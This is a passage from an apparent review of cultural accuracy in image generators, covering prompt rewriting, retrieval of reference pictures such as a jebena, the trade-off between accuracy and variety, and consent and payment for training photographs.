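| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |

The rewriting made the three commercial systems' images less varied, although they had started out the most varied. The paper suggests that the systems' built-in diversity measures may conflict with the new prompts. One of its example rewrites specifies a middle-aged man, which leaves a system less room to vary the people it shows than an open prompt would. The paper lists an eighth generator, GPT-5-image, but its results are identical to those of GPT-Image-1 in every column, so they add no evidence.

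The classifier is another source of doubt. It found 395 fewer faces in the Stable Diffusion pictures after the prompts were rewritten, partly because it is worse at detecting some non-Western faces. The experiment also lacks a comparison with plain GPT-4o rewriting, so the facts may contribute less than the rewriting itself. Some of the facts concern clothing and customs, but the paper did not test whether the pictures showed these correctly.

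### Supplying reference pictures

Giving a model reference pictures of an object, such as a jebena, makes it less dependent on what it learned about that object in training. Re-Imagen, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, searches a database for images and captions related to the prompt and uses them as references. Its developers included retrieved pictures in each training example to teach it to combine them with the text. During generation, it alternates between guidance from the prompt and guidance from the references. In human ratings of generated images of dogs, foods, landmarks, birds and characters, retrieval improved accuracy most for the less common subjects.

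Retrieval moves part of the long-tail problem from the training data to the database. Retrieval can cover a new dish as soon as someone adds a good photograph to the database, without retraining the model. But a search for "banku" may return pictures of a bank, and a search for "Nigerian market" may return mostly tourists' photographs. The model can also copy too much from the retrieved photograph, including the pose or background.

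Some commercial products now search the web before generating an image. Google, for example, connected Gemini 3 Pro Image to its search engine in 2025. If the search returns a photograph of a jebena, the model gets the shape directly. A written description works like a longer prompt, and helps only if the model can turn "a round clay body with a long neck" into the right shape.

Outsiders could test this on closed systems by asking for a jebena many times by name, then with a detailed description, and then with a photograph attached. If the description is enough, the model can draw the pot but hasn't connected it with its name. If only the photograph works, the model probably hasn't learned the shape, though the description may also have been too vague. Testers would need to see the revised prompts, because if the service adds its own description, the first request no longer tests the name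 alone.

### Accuracy against variety

Remedies that make pictures more accurate can also make them more alike. Ji and Adar's quiz favours photographs that clearly show a subject's typical features. This works for a single species, but they point out that the thrush family has 193 species, so no small set of pictures can represent it. A national dress with many regional forms presents the same problem.

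Liu and colleagues' copying penalty shows that developers can recover some of the variety. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the average difference between pictures for the same new prompt from 0.317 to 0.379. The CLIP score fell from 0.824 to 0.814, which would normally suggest a small loss of accuracy. But CLIP scores were also lower for the versions that people preferred, so the fall is weak evidence of a real loss.

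The right amount of variety depends on the prompt. Pictures of jebenas can differ in setting, lighting and decoration but should all be recognisable as jebenas, while pictures of "a house" can differ in almost everything. Adding the same amount of variety to every prompt will therefore make some pictures wrong or leave others too similar. Google's tuning of Gemini added too much variety to historical pictures, which made them wrong.

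### Consent and payment

Improving coverage means collecting more pictures from people the data has mostly left out. Chuang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both collected their pictures from public web pages. A Bengali family's photographs, which an English-only filter would have excluded, may now be in a training set without anyone having asked the family. Wang and colleagues automatically removed harmful images and personal information, but this doesn't mean that people agreed to the use of the remaining pictures.

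Smaller datasets can still raise problems of copyright and consent. The people who chose pictures for SCoFT agreed to take part, but they could take pictures from Google searches, so many of the pictures may belong to someone else. Liu and colleagues share links instead of the images, state that they don't own the copyright, and acknowledge that they haven't addressed the original Stable Diffusion's use of images without consent. Wikimedia's photographs have licences that allow reuse, but a photographer's licence doesn't show that the people in the picture agreed to that reuse, and many licences require a credit that a generated picture doesn't give.

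Local knowledge is often harder to obtain than computing power. SCoFT needed 2.5 hours of computing per country and at least five people who could tell a good picture from a misleading one and write an accurate caption. A company that sells the improved model would profit from their work, which raises the question of payment. The company could instead commission original photographs, with permission from everyone shown. At an invented price of $10 each, 150 photographs for one country would cost $1,500, while 100 billion photographs would cost $1 trillion.
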